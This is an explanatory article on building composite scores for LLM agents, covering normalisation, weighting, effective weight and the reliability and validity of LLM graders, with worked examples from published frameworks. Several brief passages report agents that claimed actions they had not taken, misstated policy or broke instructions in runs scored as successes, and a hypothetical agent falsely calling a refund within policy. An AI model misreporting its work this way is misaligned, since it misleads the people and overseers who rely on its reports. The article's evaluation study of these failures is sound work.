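# Composite weighted scores for LLM agents and the validity of LLM graders

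## What a composite score and an LLM grader are

A composite score combines several measurements of one thing into a single number, as a university ranking does with research output, teaching and staffing. Evaluators of artificial intelligence compute such scores for agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that acts over several steps, usually by calling software tools. The measurements may cover how often the agent finishes its task, how much it costs to run and whether it follows the rules. Often a second LLM, called an LLM grader, supplies some of these measurements by reading what the agent did and marking it. Much of the literature calls the grader an LLM judge.

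### Agents, runs and trajectories

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) describes an agent as a control loop around a language model, in which the system plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its surroundings and decides when to stop. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues a $38 refund and sends a confirmation message. This one attempt at the task is called a run. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool result, and the final answer.

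Evaluators want the whole record because the last message can mislead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The outcome alone isn't enough either, because the shop's agent could refund the right amount without verifying who was asking, and a test that checked only the refund would pass it.

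Each quantity in the composite score is a sub-metric. For the kettle run, the sub-metrics might be whether the agent processed the refund (yes or no), a cost of four cents, a duration of nine seconds and a courtesy mark of 4 out of 5. These have different units, so the evaluator has to convert them to a common scale before adding them up, a step called normalisation.

### The weighted sum

Most composite scores for agents use the same formula:

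Total = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₙ·sₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each s is the agent's score on one sub-metric, on the common scale, and each w is the weight the evaluator gives that sub-metric. Because the weights sum to 1 and none is negative, the total stays on the same scale and falls between the agent's lowest and highest scores. Here is the sum for two invented agents. Every score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher cost score means a cheaper agent.

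| Sub-metric | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 90 | 78 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 40 | 85 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **74** | **78.5** |

Agent A's total is 45 + 8 + 21 = 74, and Agent B's is 39 + 17 + 22.5 = 78.5. Agent B comes out ahead by 4.5 points although Agent A is clearly the more accurate. Accuracy is worth 6 points to A, safety 1.5 points to B, and cost 9 points to B. Cost has the smallest weight of the three and still settles the matter, because the two agents lie 45 points apart on it. (How much a sub-metric really moves the totals is its effective weight, which can differ a good deal from the published one.)

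Frameworks differ mainly in which scores they add up. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) sums ten scores, including planning, memory, tool selection and security, with weights between 0.06 and 0.15. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, a framework for agents in business use. It has five parts (cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability), each weighted 0.2 unless the user changes the weights.

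A total is useful because, as Nag and colleagues point out, ten separate scores are hard to compare across many agents. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of systems built from several cooperating agents, gives the same weighted formula but warns that a high total can hide a serious weakness in one part, so readers also need the breakdown. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight dimensions side by side and allows a total only when a particular decision needs one. The evaluator must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for that use. The paper offers no default weights.

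### Where the scores come from

A sub-metric can get its value from a program, a person or a language model.

An exact check is a program that tests a definite fact. For the kettle run, it would query the shop's database and confirm that a refund of $38 exists. Such checks are fast, cheap and return the same result every time. According to Anthropic, they are also brittle, because they reject valid answers that arrive in a form the programmer did not expect. They only work when there is a definite fact to test, so they can't assess whether the agent explained the refund clearly.

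For that, an evaluator can ask someone who knows customer service to read the trajectory and rate it. Anthropic describes expert human judgment as the gold standard, but slow and expensive, and uses it to check model-based graders. But reviews of two decades of human evaluation of computer-written text, cited in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), found that researchers often left their criteria vague or undefined and that raters then understood them in different ways.

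An LLM grader is a language model that marks an agent's work in place of a person. The evaluator gives it all or part of the agent's trajectory, a criterion such as "the agent explained the resolution clearly", and sometimes a reference answer. The model returns a mark, often with a written explanation. Some graders mark one item at a time, and others choose the better of two. A weighted total needs a number for each agent, which the first kind supplies directly.

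Frameworks commonly mix these sources, sometimes within one sub-metric. To check whether an attacker has tampered with a user's request, Nag and colleagues first have a program measure how close in meaning the original request is to the text the agent's model received. They use an LLM grader only when the similarity falls below a threshold, to decide whether the text still expresses the user's intention.

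### Why LLM graders spread

Agents produce letters, plans, reports and conversations, which rarely have one correct version to compare against. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They had this problem when grading chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended, two-part questions, and found human ratings too slow and expensive to collect at scale. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the grader, it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

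LLM graders also became common largely because they are fast and cheap. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gathered about 541,000 judgments from 21 grader models in five weeks, which no ordinary panel of experts could match. The models they tested cost between $0.15 and $5.00 per million tokens of input in April 2026 (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, reading a 20,000-token trajectory costs between 0.3 and 10 cents. Norman and colleagues call LLM grading the dominant way of evaluating language models.

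Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM graders before anyone had properly tested four assumptions: that the models can stand in for human judges, evaluate competently, scale up and save money. One of their examples is a collection of news summaries that human raters had scored for fluency and other qualities. Later researchers used it to show that LLM graders agree with people. But the human raters had compared five summaries at once on a scale of 1 to 5, while the LLM graders scored single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or picked the better of two. Some LLM graders also used a different definition of fluency, or none. These differences make it hard to say what agreement between the graders and the human raters means.

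### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a grader or any other instrument can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Validity is whether it captures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute poor reliability to random error and poor validity to systematic error.

Suppose an LLM grader scores the kettle trajectory three times for courtesy and gives 60, 85 and 70. The trajectory has not changed, so the variation comes from the grader, which is unreliable. The evaluator can grade each trajectory many times and average the scores, so that the random errors largely cancel.

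Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days. The agent refunds a kettle that the customer bought 90 days ago and writes that the refund "falls within our policy". The grader accepts that claim without checking it and passes the run, and it does the same on all of a hundred repeats. Its verdict is perfectly reliable but wrong, so averaging the repeats only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

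Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven grader models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed the right answer, for instance by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed the direction of those changes. When set to a comparable level of steadiness, the graders correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a new verdict. The study tested claims about research, not the trajectories of agents, so the second figure may be higher or lower for a customer-service grader. An evaluator who tested only for steadiness would miss the problem in either setting.

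Norman and colleagues make the same point about graders that choose between two answers. A grader that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it is given the same pair in the same order. Zheng and colleagues had already measured this bias in 2023 by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changed. Comparing a grader's verdicts with people's is a separate check, and Cohen's kappa measures that agreement after discounting the agreement expected by chance.

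"Reliability" can also describe the agent rather than the grader. In Mehta's framework, it means an agent's ability to succeed on the same task repeatedly. One agent there completed 72.3% of tasks in a single run but only 58.3% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. An inconsistent agent and an inconsistent grader can produce the same spread of scores, so the evaluator has to grade the same trajectory repeatedly to tell them apart.

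### Accuracy, safety and trust

Composite scores for agents often have parts named accuracy, safety and trust, and the names carry less information than one might hope.

Accuracy has the most consistent definition of the three. The 2026 framework by Raza and colleagues defines it as closeness to the true value or to one accepted as true. Mehta's "efficacy" is nearly the same measure applied to tasks, such as the share of software tests that an agent's code passes. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), which evaluates a home assistant for families, uses an LLM grader to judge "response accuracy", meaning whether an answer is correct in meaning and complete. The name of a score can still mislead. AgentAudit's "tool correctness" score, which has one of the two largest weights, compares a tool's output with the truth, so it falls when a flight-search tool returns a false price, even if the agent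 reports that price faithfully.

Safety usually means the absence of harm, but frameworks differ in which harms they count. The 2026 framework covers harmful outputs and actions, resistance to attack, and leaks of private data. Mehta groups safety, security and compliance with company policy under "assurance", and calculates policy adherence as 1 minus the share of policy-critical actions that broke a rule. An agent that took 50 such actions and broke a rule in two of them would score 0.96. The home-assistant evaluation instead measures whether responses are ethical and harmless, which a grader can judge from the text alone. An agent that politely refunds the wrong person might do well on that evaluation but badly on Mehta's.

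"Trust" varies most. For Nag and colleagues it is the name of the whole total, the Composite Trust Score, so an agent can lose trust by planning badly. The 2026 framework treats trustworthiness as an umbrella over all eight of its dimensions, efficiency among them. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* "trust and safety" is one part out of eight, with a weight of 0.20. *Agoran* (2025), a design for agents that negotiate over mobile-network capacity, has a trust score of an entirely different kind:

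T = 0.15·S + 0.85·C

S measures how well an agent's decisions fit the valid offers, the objectives and the mediator's recommendation, and C measures the coherence of its messages. Fixed rules produce both numbers, without an LLM grader. An agent with perfectly coherent messages would keep 85% of the available trust even if S were zero.

The 2025 review by Raza and colleagues offers another formula, T = (C + R + I)/S, where C is credibility, R is reliability, I is alignment with the user, and S is here the degree to which the agent pursues its own goals. Since T grows without limit as S approaches zero, it would need rescaling before it could enter a weighted sum. The review also distinguishes trust, a user's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that trust. By this distinction, all these scores are attempts to measure trustworthiness,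 because none of them records whether anyone relied on the agent. A trust score of 90 in one framework measures something largely different from a 90 in another.

### From run to total

A composite score is produced in four steps, and an error in any of them carries into the total. The agent produces a run, a program, person or LLM grades it, a formula converts the grade to a common scale, and a weighted sum combines the scaled scores into the total.

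Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grading program rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks contained randomness that made an exact match impossible. After these faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, the score rose to 95%. The new software accounts for some of that rise, but a weighted total that used the original 42% would still have included the error caused by the faults.

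An error of e points in a score with weight w moves the total by w × e points. In the table of invented agents, safety has a weight of 0.3 and Agent B leads by 4.5 points. If the grader had marked Agent A's safety 15 points too low, the agents' correct totals would be equal.

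## Choosing the sub-metrics and putting them on one scale

A composite score should support a decision, and that decision determines which sub-metrics belong in it. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, which covers indices that compare countries, says to define an index's objectives and users first. It also says that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time.

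### Start with the decision

Suppose the online shop must decide whether its refund agent may go live. This is a yes-or-no decision about one agent, so the shop needs a minimum standard for each sub-metric more than it needs a total. In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe a procedure for such decisions, parts of which they tried out in a global bank. The people responsible for the business, the model and the risk agree on a minimum and a target for each sub-metric before they see any results. An agent that misses any minimum fails, whatever its other scores. The procedure uses a weighted total only to rank candidates.

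A buyer comparing several suppliers often has weaker evidence about each. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) scores competing platforms, but its cost and latency scores rely on the vendors' own figures. Its proposed protocol checks a platform's controls before scoring anything, on the grounds that no capability score should make up for a failed authorisation control.

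A weighted total is best suited to a ranking, such as a public leaderboard, where readers want an order and a strong result on one sub-metric may reasonably offset a weak result on another. In a regression test, which checks whether a new version of an agent is worse than the last one, the scale has to stay the same across versions. The developer should also read each sub-metric separately, because a version that is faster but less safe can get the same total.

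When many readers with different needs will use the results, the evaluator can publish the separate scores as a profile, as the 2026 framework by Raza and colleagues does. That framework converts every result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and gives a confidence interval for each score. If no suitable test exists for a dimension, the profile shows "not applicable" instead of zero, so that readers do not mistake a missing measurement for a failure. Raza and colleagues prefer a profile partly because capability tests can dominate a total score.

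*Seclens* (2026), an evaluation of how well models find security flaws in software, measures each model once and then computes a separate total for each professional role, using that role's own weights. If a dimension has no data, the formula leaves it out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. The total stays on the same scale, but it no longer covers everything its name suggests.

### What task completion hides

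Most tests of agents measure whether the agent finished its task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) looked at what else happened while the agent worked. They gave agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o three jobs managing cloud computers and ran each job three times.

In one job, an agent had to close off a storage area that had exposed sensitive data to the public. It completed the task every time, so a test of completion would have given it full marks. But it did the steps in the correct order in only 33% of runs, never looked up which other services depended on the storage, and retrieved 13.1% of the stored information it needed.

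Another job was to cut costs by shutting down underused servers. The agent followed the correct order in every run but consulted the company's policy before acting in only 33% of them. It never completed the task, because it stopped to ask permission before shutting anything down. The policy required approval for such changes, so stopping may well have been right. Scoring agents on task completion can therefore mark them down for being cautious, as well as miss carelessness. The percentages are rough because each job was run only three times, but the gaps between them are large.

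Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in a different paper also called *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They used τ-bench, which tests how agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In 27% to 78% of the runs that the test counted as successes, the agent broke a rule, for example by misstating a policy or reporting an action it had not taken. GPT-5 graded the runs for these violations and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact rates depend on how good and impartial a grader it was.

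A count of violations needs some measure of their severity before it can go into a total. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on a successor to τ-bench. The agent had violated its instructions at least once in 48 of them (83%). Across all the Claude runs in the study, though, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A shop would care far less about that than about a refund to the wrong person.

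Cao and colleagues sort their sub-metrics into four groups: whether the agent completed the task, what resources it used, how well it served the user, and whether it followed the rules and told the truth. They also judge actions separately from statements. In the kettle example, the agent could issue a refund that the policy allows and then tell the customer something false about the policy. From a single "compliance" score, a reader could not tell whether the action or the statement was wrong.

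If a program can check one of these things, it should. In a third job, several agents diagnosed a slow payment service. Akshathala and colleagues found from the logs that the agents had completed the task in 33% of runs and had never consulted the policy before acting, but their LLM grader gave the job 100% for both completion and safety.

### Counting the same thing twice

Adding a sub-metric that measures the same thing as an existing one gives that thing extra weight in the composite score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that if two perfectly correlated indicators have weights w₁ and w₂, the one thing they measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂.

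Mehta's CLEAR framework contains an example. It defines two measures of value for money:

Cost-normalised accuracy = accuracy / cost per task × 100

Cost per success = total cost / number of successful tasks

The total cost is the cost per task times the number of tasks, so cost per success equals cost per task divided by accuracy. Cost-normalised accuracy is 100 divided by cost per success, so an agent that scores 14.5 on it has a cost per success of 100/14.5, or about $6.90. An evaluator who included both metrics in a composite score alongside cost and accuracy would count cost three times.

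Sub-metrics that overlap only partly can also influence the total more than their weights suggest. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighted one third each. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although their weights are equal.

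However, the builder should not drop every correlated sub-metric, and has to consider what the sub-metrics mean as well as how strongly they correlate. The OECD handbook describes an index of companies' readiness for online business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but these may still be two different aspects of adopting technology.

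LLM graders can add to the correlation between sub-metrics. When one grader gives several marks to the same piece of work, a good or bad general impression may influence all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in 12 models that scored essays on several traits. After allowing for the real quality of the essays, the traits' marks still had an average correlation of 0.26, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. On one of the essay sets, two human raters had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, compared with a median of 0.37 for the models. Five marks from one grader, human or LLM, therefore provide less information than five independent marks would.

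Double counting does not always change the ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of agents on long financial tasks, averages nine sub-metrics. An LLM grader supplies six of them, so it controls 67% of the weight, although nobody chose that figure. When *FinTrace* instead gave the graded and the computed sub-metrics half the weight each, the new ranking of 13 models correlated at 0.974 with the old one. But scores did change, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from about 0.79 to 0.83, enough to cross a pass mark of 0.8.

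### Methods of normalisation

The sub-metrics now need a common scale, and Mehta's test of CLEAR provides real figures for this. Six agents carried out 300 business tasks, ranging from customer support to legal compliance. Two used ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The other four were Reflexion, Plan-Execute, ToolFormer and Domain-Tuned. Reflexion reviews its own attempts and tries again. Plan-Execute uses an expensive model to plan and mostly a cheaper one to carry out the plan. ToolFormer is based on a method for teaching models to use tools, and Domain-Tuned is a smaller model with extra training for this kind of work.

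| Agent | Efficacy (%) | Cost per task ($) | Latency (seconds) | Policy adherence | Eight successes in a row (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3 | 0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7 | 0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9 | 1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5 | 1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3 | 2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3 |
| Reflexion | 74.1 | 5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2 |

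Each column measures one of CLEAR's five dimensions, and policy adherence represents assurance. CLEAR defines a second measure of latency, the share of tasks an agent finishes within an agreed time, such as 3 seconds for customer support or 30 seconds for writing code.

Mehta labels the last column pass@8, but it shows how often an agent succeeded in all eight attempts. Many researchers, including Cao and colleagues, call that "pass^k" and use "pass@k" for at least one success in k attempts. In Cao's retail tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.92 on pass@4 and 0.58 on pass^4. Domain-Tuned's 72.8% in this column is also higher than its efficacy of 70.3%, although no agent can succeed eight times in a row more often than it succeeds once on the same tasks. Mehta measured reliability on a sample of only 60 tasks, which may have been easier for that agent than the full set.

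Before scaling the sub-metrics, the evaluator has to convert them so that a higher score is always better. The four main scaling methods follow, where x is an agent's raw result.

- **Min-max:** s = (x − min) / (max − min), or (max − x) / (max − min) where lower is better. The best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
- **Z-score:** s = (x − mean) / standard deviation, with the sign reversed where lower is better. An average agent gets 0.
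- **Rank:** s = 1 + the number of agents with a better result.
- **Fixed reference point:** the evaluator compares x with a value chosen in advance. With a cap c on a cost, for instance, s = 1 − x/c, or 0 if x is above c.

These are the six agents' costs under each method. The fixed cap is the $0.50 per task that *Seclens* uses.

| Agent | Cost ($) | Min-max | Z-score | Rank | Fixed cap of $0.50 |
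|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.46 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Plan-Execute | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 3 | 0 |
| ToolFormer | 1.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 4 | 0 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 2.87 | 0.46 | −0.55 | 5 | 0 |
| Reflexion | 5.12 | 0.00 | −1.89 | 6 | 0 |

**Min-max** is the most common method, and its main weakness is that the best and worst agents set the scale for all the others. The European Commission's guide warns that outliers can become unintended benchmarks. The method also stretches small differences. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data science competitions, gives the best model in each competition 1 and the worst 0. If all the models scored between 0.90 and 0.91 in one competition and between 0.60 and 0.90 in another, a gap of 0.01 in the first would count as much as a gap of 0.30 in the second. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which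 tests agents' social behaviour in games, sets the ends of the scale at quantiles near the edges of the distribution and cuts off whatever lies beyond them, which reduces the influence of outliers.

**Z-scores** give every sub-metric the same spread, so none dominates merely because its results vary more. But they have no fixed upper or lower limit, and Paruolo and colleagues expect them to work less well when a few results lie far from the rest. The mean and standard deviation used to calculate them also change from one round of testing to the next.

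**Ranking** removes the influence of outliers, but it also discards the size of every difference. The four-cent difference between Domain-Tuned and ReAct-GPT-o3 counts as much as the $2.25 difference between ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses ranks so that a counselling transcript with unusually wide margins counts no more than any other. For each transcript, it ranks models on five measures, averages the ranks and then ranks the averages.

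With all three of these methods, an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the comparison. **Fixed reference points** avoid this, so they are the natural choice for regression tests and release decisions. *Seclens* uses fixed caps for this reason. However, the points are hard to choose. A cap of $0.50 may suit the search for security flaws, but it gives four agents in the table a score of zero, even though one of them costs four times as much as another.

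Ali and colleagues tie their reference points to the decision. A result at the agreed minimum scores 0 and a result at the target scores 1:

s = (x − minimum) / (target − minimum)

For the bank's credit memos, the minimum standard was a 10% rate of unsupported sentences, and the target was 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 had a rate of 1.6%, so it scores (1.6 − 10) / (5 − 10) = 1.68. Meta's Llama 4 had a rate of 3.2% and scores 1.36. Scores are capped at 3 so that one outstanding result can't make up for a weak one. For including the key facts, the target was 55% and the two models reached 99% and 96%, so both score 3 despite the difference between them.

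An expert's result can also serve as the reference. In *OR-License* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, a score of 1 means that the agent matched an expert's solution. Dividing one result by another only makes sense if both are positive, but investment returns can be zero or negative, so the test adds 1 to each return before dividing in its two investment tasks. An agent that earned 5% where the expert earned 10% would score 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95, whereas dividing the raw returns would give 0.50.

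Bands are a coarser kind of fixed scale. In the framework by Raza and colleagues, a success rate from 0.6 up to 0.8 falls into band 3, so all six of Mehta's agents would get the same mark for efficacy. The framework assigns bands by quartile for some comparative measures, such as how often a grader prefers one model's answers to another's. Those bands change with the group of models being compared, although they look as fixed as the others.

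### Recomputing the CLEAR totals

CLEAR scales cost and latency by min-max and leaves the other three dimensions as they are. The totals below use its default weights of 0.2. The formula does not state a direction for cost and latency, but only "lower is better" makes sense. For Plan-Execute, the scaled cost is (5.12 − 1.24) / (5.12 − 0.27) = 0.80 and the scaled latency is (12.7 − 6.8) / (12.7 − 3.8) = 0.66. The total is then

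0.2 × (0.80 + 0.66 + 0.719 + 0.88 + 0.645) = 0.74

The next table shows this total for every agent, along with the totals under two variations. One adds an imaginary seventh agent that costs $20 per task and takes 40 seconds. The other keeps the original six agents but scales all five dimensions by min-max.

| Agent | CLEAR's rule | With a seventh agent | All five scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
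| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Plan-Execute | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| ToolFormer | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Reflexion | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Adding the seventh agent moves Plan-Execute ahead of ReAct-GPT-o3, although neither has changed. The seventh agent is so slow and expensive that it stretches the cost and latency scales, which pushes the other agents' scores closer together. ReAct-GPT-o3's advantage over Plan-Execute on those two dimensions shrinks from 0.097 to 0.024 points of the total. Plan-Execute's advantage on the other three stays at 0.037, which is now the larger of the two. A supplier could exploit this by entering a deliberately bad product alongside its real one.

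Scaling all five dimensions has a greater effect. ReAct-GPT-o3 falls from second place to fifth because it has the lowest efficacy and reliability of the six and now scores zero on both. Under CLEAR's own rule, it scored 0.687 for efficacy and 0.521 for reliability.

Neither version is simply correct. CLEAR's rule makes small differences in cost look large next to differences in efficacy, while scaling all five dimensions treats a gap of 5.4 percentage points in efficacy as the full distance from worst to best. Each version implies a trade between cost and efficacy, which a manager can judge much more easily than a weight of 0.2. Under CLEAR's rule, saving one dollar per task makes up for losing about 21 percentage points of efficacy. With all five dimensions scaled, the same saving makes up for losing about 1.1 points.

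A one-unit change in a sub-metric's raw value moves the total by the sub-metric's weight divided by the width of its scale, so a narrower scale gives the sub-metric more influence. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues call this hidden weighting in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (2024). They changed only the upper and lower ends of the scales in two indices of countries' environmental and digital performance, and the rankings changed substantially.

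### Effective weight

Effective weight, or how much a sub-metric really moves the totals, has an exact formula, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to work on psychological testing in the late 1960s. For a sub-metric s with nominal weight w and a total T, it is

effective weight = covariance of w·s and T / variance of T

The covariance is large if the sub-metric varies a lot and moves in the same direction as the total. The effective weights add up to 1, as the nominal weights do. These are the values for CLEAR, along with each dimension's correlation with the total under CLEAR's rule.

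| Dimension | Nominal weight | Effective weight, CLEAR's rule | Effective weight, all five scaled | Correlation with total, CLEAR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Latency | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Efficacy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| Assurance | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

CLEAR's rule combines five dimensions, but cost and latency account for practically all of the differences between the six agents' total scores because their scaled values cover wider ranges. Scaled cost runs from 0 to 1 and can change the total by 0.2, while efficacy runs only from 0.687 to 0.741 and can change it by about 0.01. Cost and latency also have a correlation of 0.98, so they amount to a single sub-metric.

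The European Commission's guide gives limits for checking this. An indicator dominates the index if its correlation with the total is above 0.95, has too little influence if the correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3, and works against the index if it is below −0.3. By these limits, cost and latency dominate CLEAR, assurance and reliability have too little influence, and efficacy works against the total. More accurate agents tend to rank lower because they tend to be slower and more expensive. Six agents are too few for precise correlations, but the pattern is clear.

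If all agents get the same score on a sub-metric, its effective weight is zero, whatever its nominal weight. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, all three models got perfect marks for tone, for referring to the right customer account and for protecting personal data, so those checks could not have changed the ranking. They would still belong in a release decision, because the next agent might fail them.

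Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights because a share of the variance should not be negative, as it is for efficacy here, and because the formula captures only linear relationships. They prefer the correlation ratio, which is the average share of the variance in the total that would disappear if one sub-metric were held constant. It is never negative and allows for curved relationships, but estimating a curve requires data from far more than six agents.

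An effective weight also describes the whole group of agents and may not hold for a particular pair. With all five dimensions scaled, efficacy has an effective weight of 0.01, because the agents that score higher on it score lower on cost and latency. But Reflexion gets 0.20 of its 0.45 points from efficacy, and without those 0.20 points it would drop well below ReAct-GPT-o3.

### The Pareto frontier

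Some comparisons between agents need neither weights nor scaling. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every sub-metric and better on at least one. A dominated agent can never have the highest weighted total, whatever positive weights a buyer chooses. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent dominates.

Mehta places three agents on the frontier: ReAct-GPT-o3 for its cost, Plan-Execute for its balance and Domain-Tuned for its reliability. No choice of sub-metrics could put ReAct-GPT-o3 there, because Domain-Tuned beats it in every column of the paper's table, including cost. Reflexion has the highest efficacy of all six agents, so none of them dominates it, although Mehta says Plan-Execute does, because it is cheaper and more reliable.

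Based on the figures in the table, the frontier consists of Domain-Tuned, Plan-Execute, ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion. Domain-Tuned dominates both ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer, so a buyer who can have Domain-Tuned has no reason to consider either. CLEAR's total still ranks ReAct-GPT-o3 second, ahead of three agents on the frontier.

Small errors can change the frontier too. ReAct-GPT4 stays on it because it beats Plan-Execute by 0.4 percentage points of efficacy, which is about one task in 300, and by 0.01 in policy adherence. Mehta's efficacy figures for each type of task also don't match the overall ones. Weighted by the number of tasks of each type, they give Domain-Tuned an efficacy of 73.4%, but the reported overall figure is 70.3%. At 73.4%, Domain-Tuned would dominate every agent except Reflexion.

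The frontier also becomes less useful as the number of sub-metrics grows, since each new one gives every agent another chance to be the best at something. It also can't settle a choice between two agents that are both on it. By the table's overall figures, Reflexion completes 3.8 more tasks per hundred than Domain-Tuned and costs $485 more per hundred tasks, or about $128 for each additional success. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the buyer values a completed task, which the weights are meant to express.

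## Setting the weights

### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, a weight sets the price of one sub-metric in terms of another. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and cost a weight of 0.2, one point of accuracy adds as much to the total as 2.5 points of the cost score. In general,

points of sub-metric j that replace one point of sub-metric i = wᵢ / wⱼ

In a weighted sum, the trade-off between metrics is the same everywhere on the scale. A rise in accuracy from 40 to 41 offsets the same loss on another metric as a rise from 98 to 99, even if users would value the two rises very differently.

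An evaluator can derive the weights from a trade-off they would accept. Suppose that whenever the online shop's refund agent fails, an employee has to finish the job, which costs $6. One extra percentage point of completed tasks then saves an average of $0.06 per task. If the cost score runs from 0 (at $0.50 per task) to 100 (at no cost), each point on it is worth $0.005 per task. One point of completion is worth 12 points of the cost score, so completion should have a weight of 12/13 (about 0.92) and cost a weight of 1/13 (about 0.08). With equal weights, the shop would value a completed task at only $0.50.

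A high score on one measure can't always make up for a failure on another. If nobody at the shop can say how many points of courtesy would make up for leaking a customer's address, no choice of weight will solve the problem.

### Equal weights

Equal weighting gives each of n sub-metrics a weight of 1/n. It takes no expertise, anyone can check it, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of adjusting the weights to favour a product. It is a reasonable default when there is no evidence that one sub-metric matters more than another.

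Equal weights, like any other weights, set how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another, and these trade-offs depend on how the evaluator happens to divide the score into components. If the components are accuracy, cost and safety, safety gets a third of the weight. If the evaluator splits safety into privacy and resistance to attack, those two components together get half.

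Mehta makes equal weights the default in CLEAR but suggests alternatives for particular industries, such as 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance in financial services. If a bank used those two weights and gave the other three dimensions 0.1 each, Plan-Execute would score 0.74 and ReAct-GPT-o3 0.73. With equal weights, ReAct-GPT-o3 leads by 0.80 to 0.74. Domain-Tuned ranks first with either set of weights because it has the best result on four of the five dimensions.

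### Asserted weights

The builders of a score often simply choose the weights they think are right. *Agoran* weights satisfaction (an agent's decisions) at 0.15 and coherence (its messages) at 0.85 in its trust score, and the only reason it gives is that this puts more emphasis on the quality of communication.

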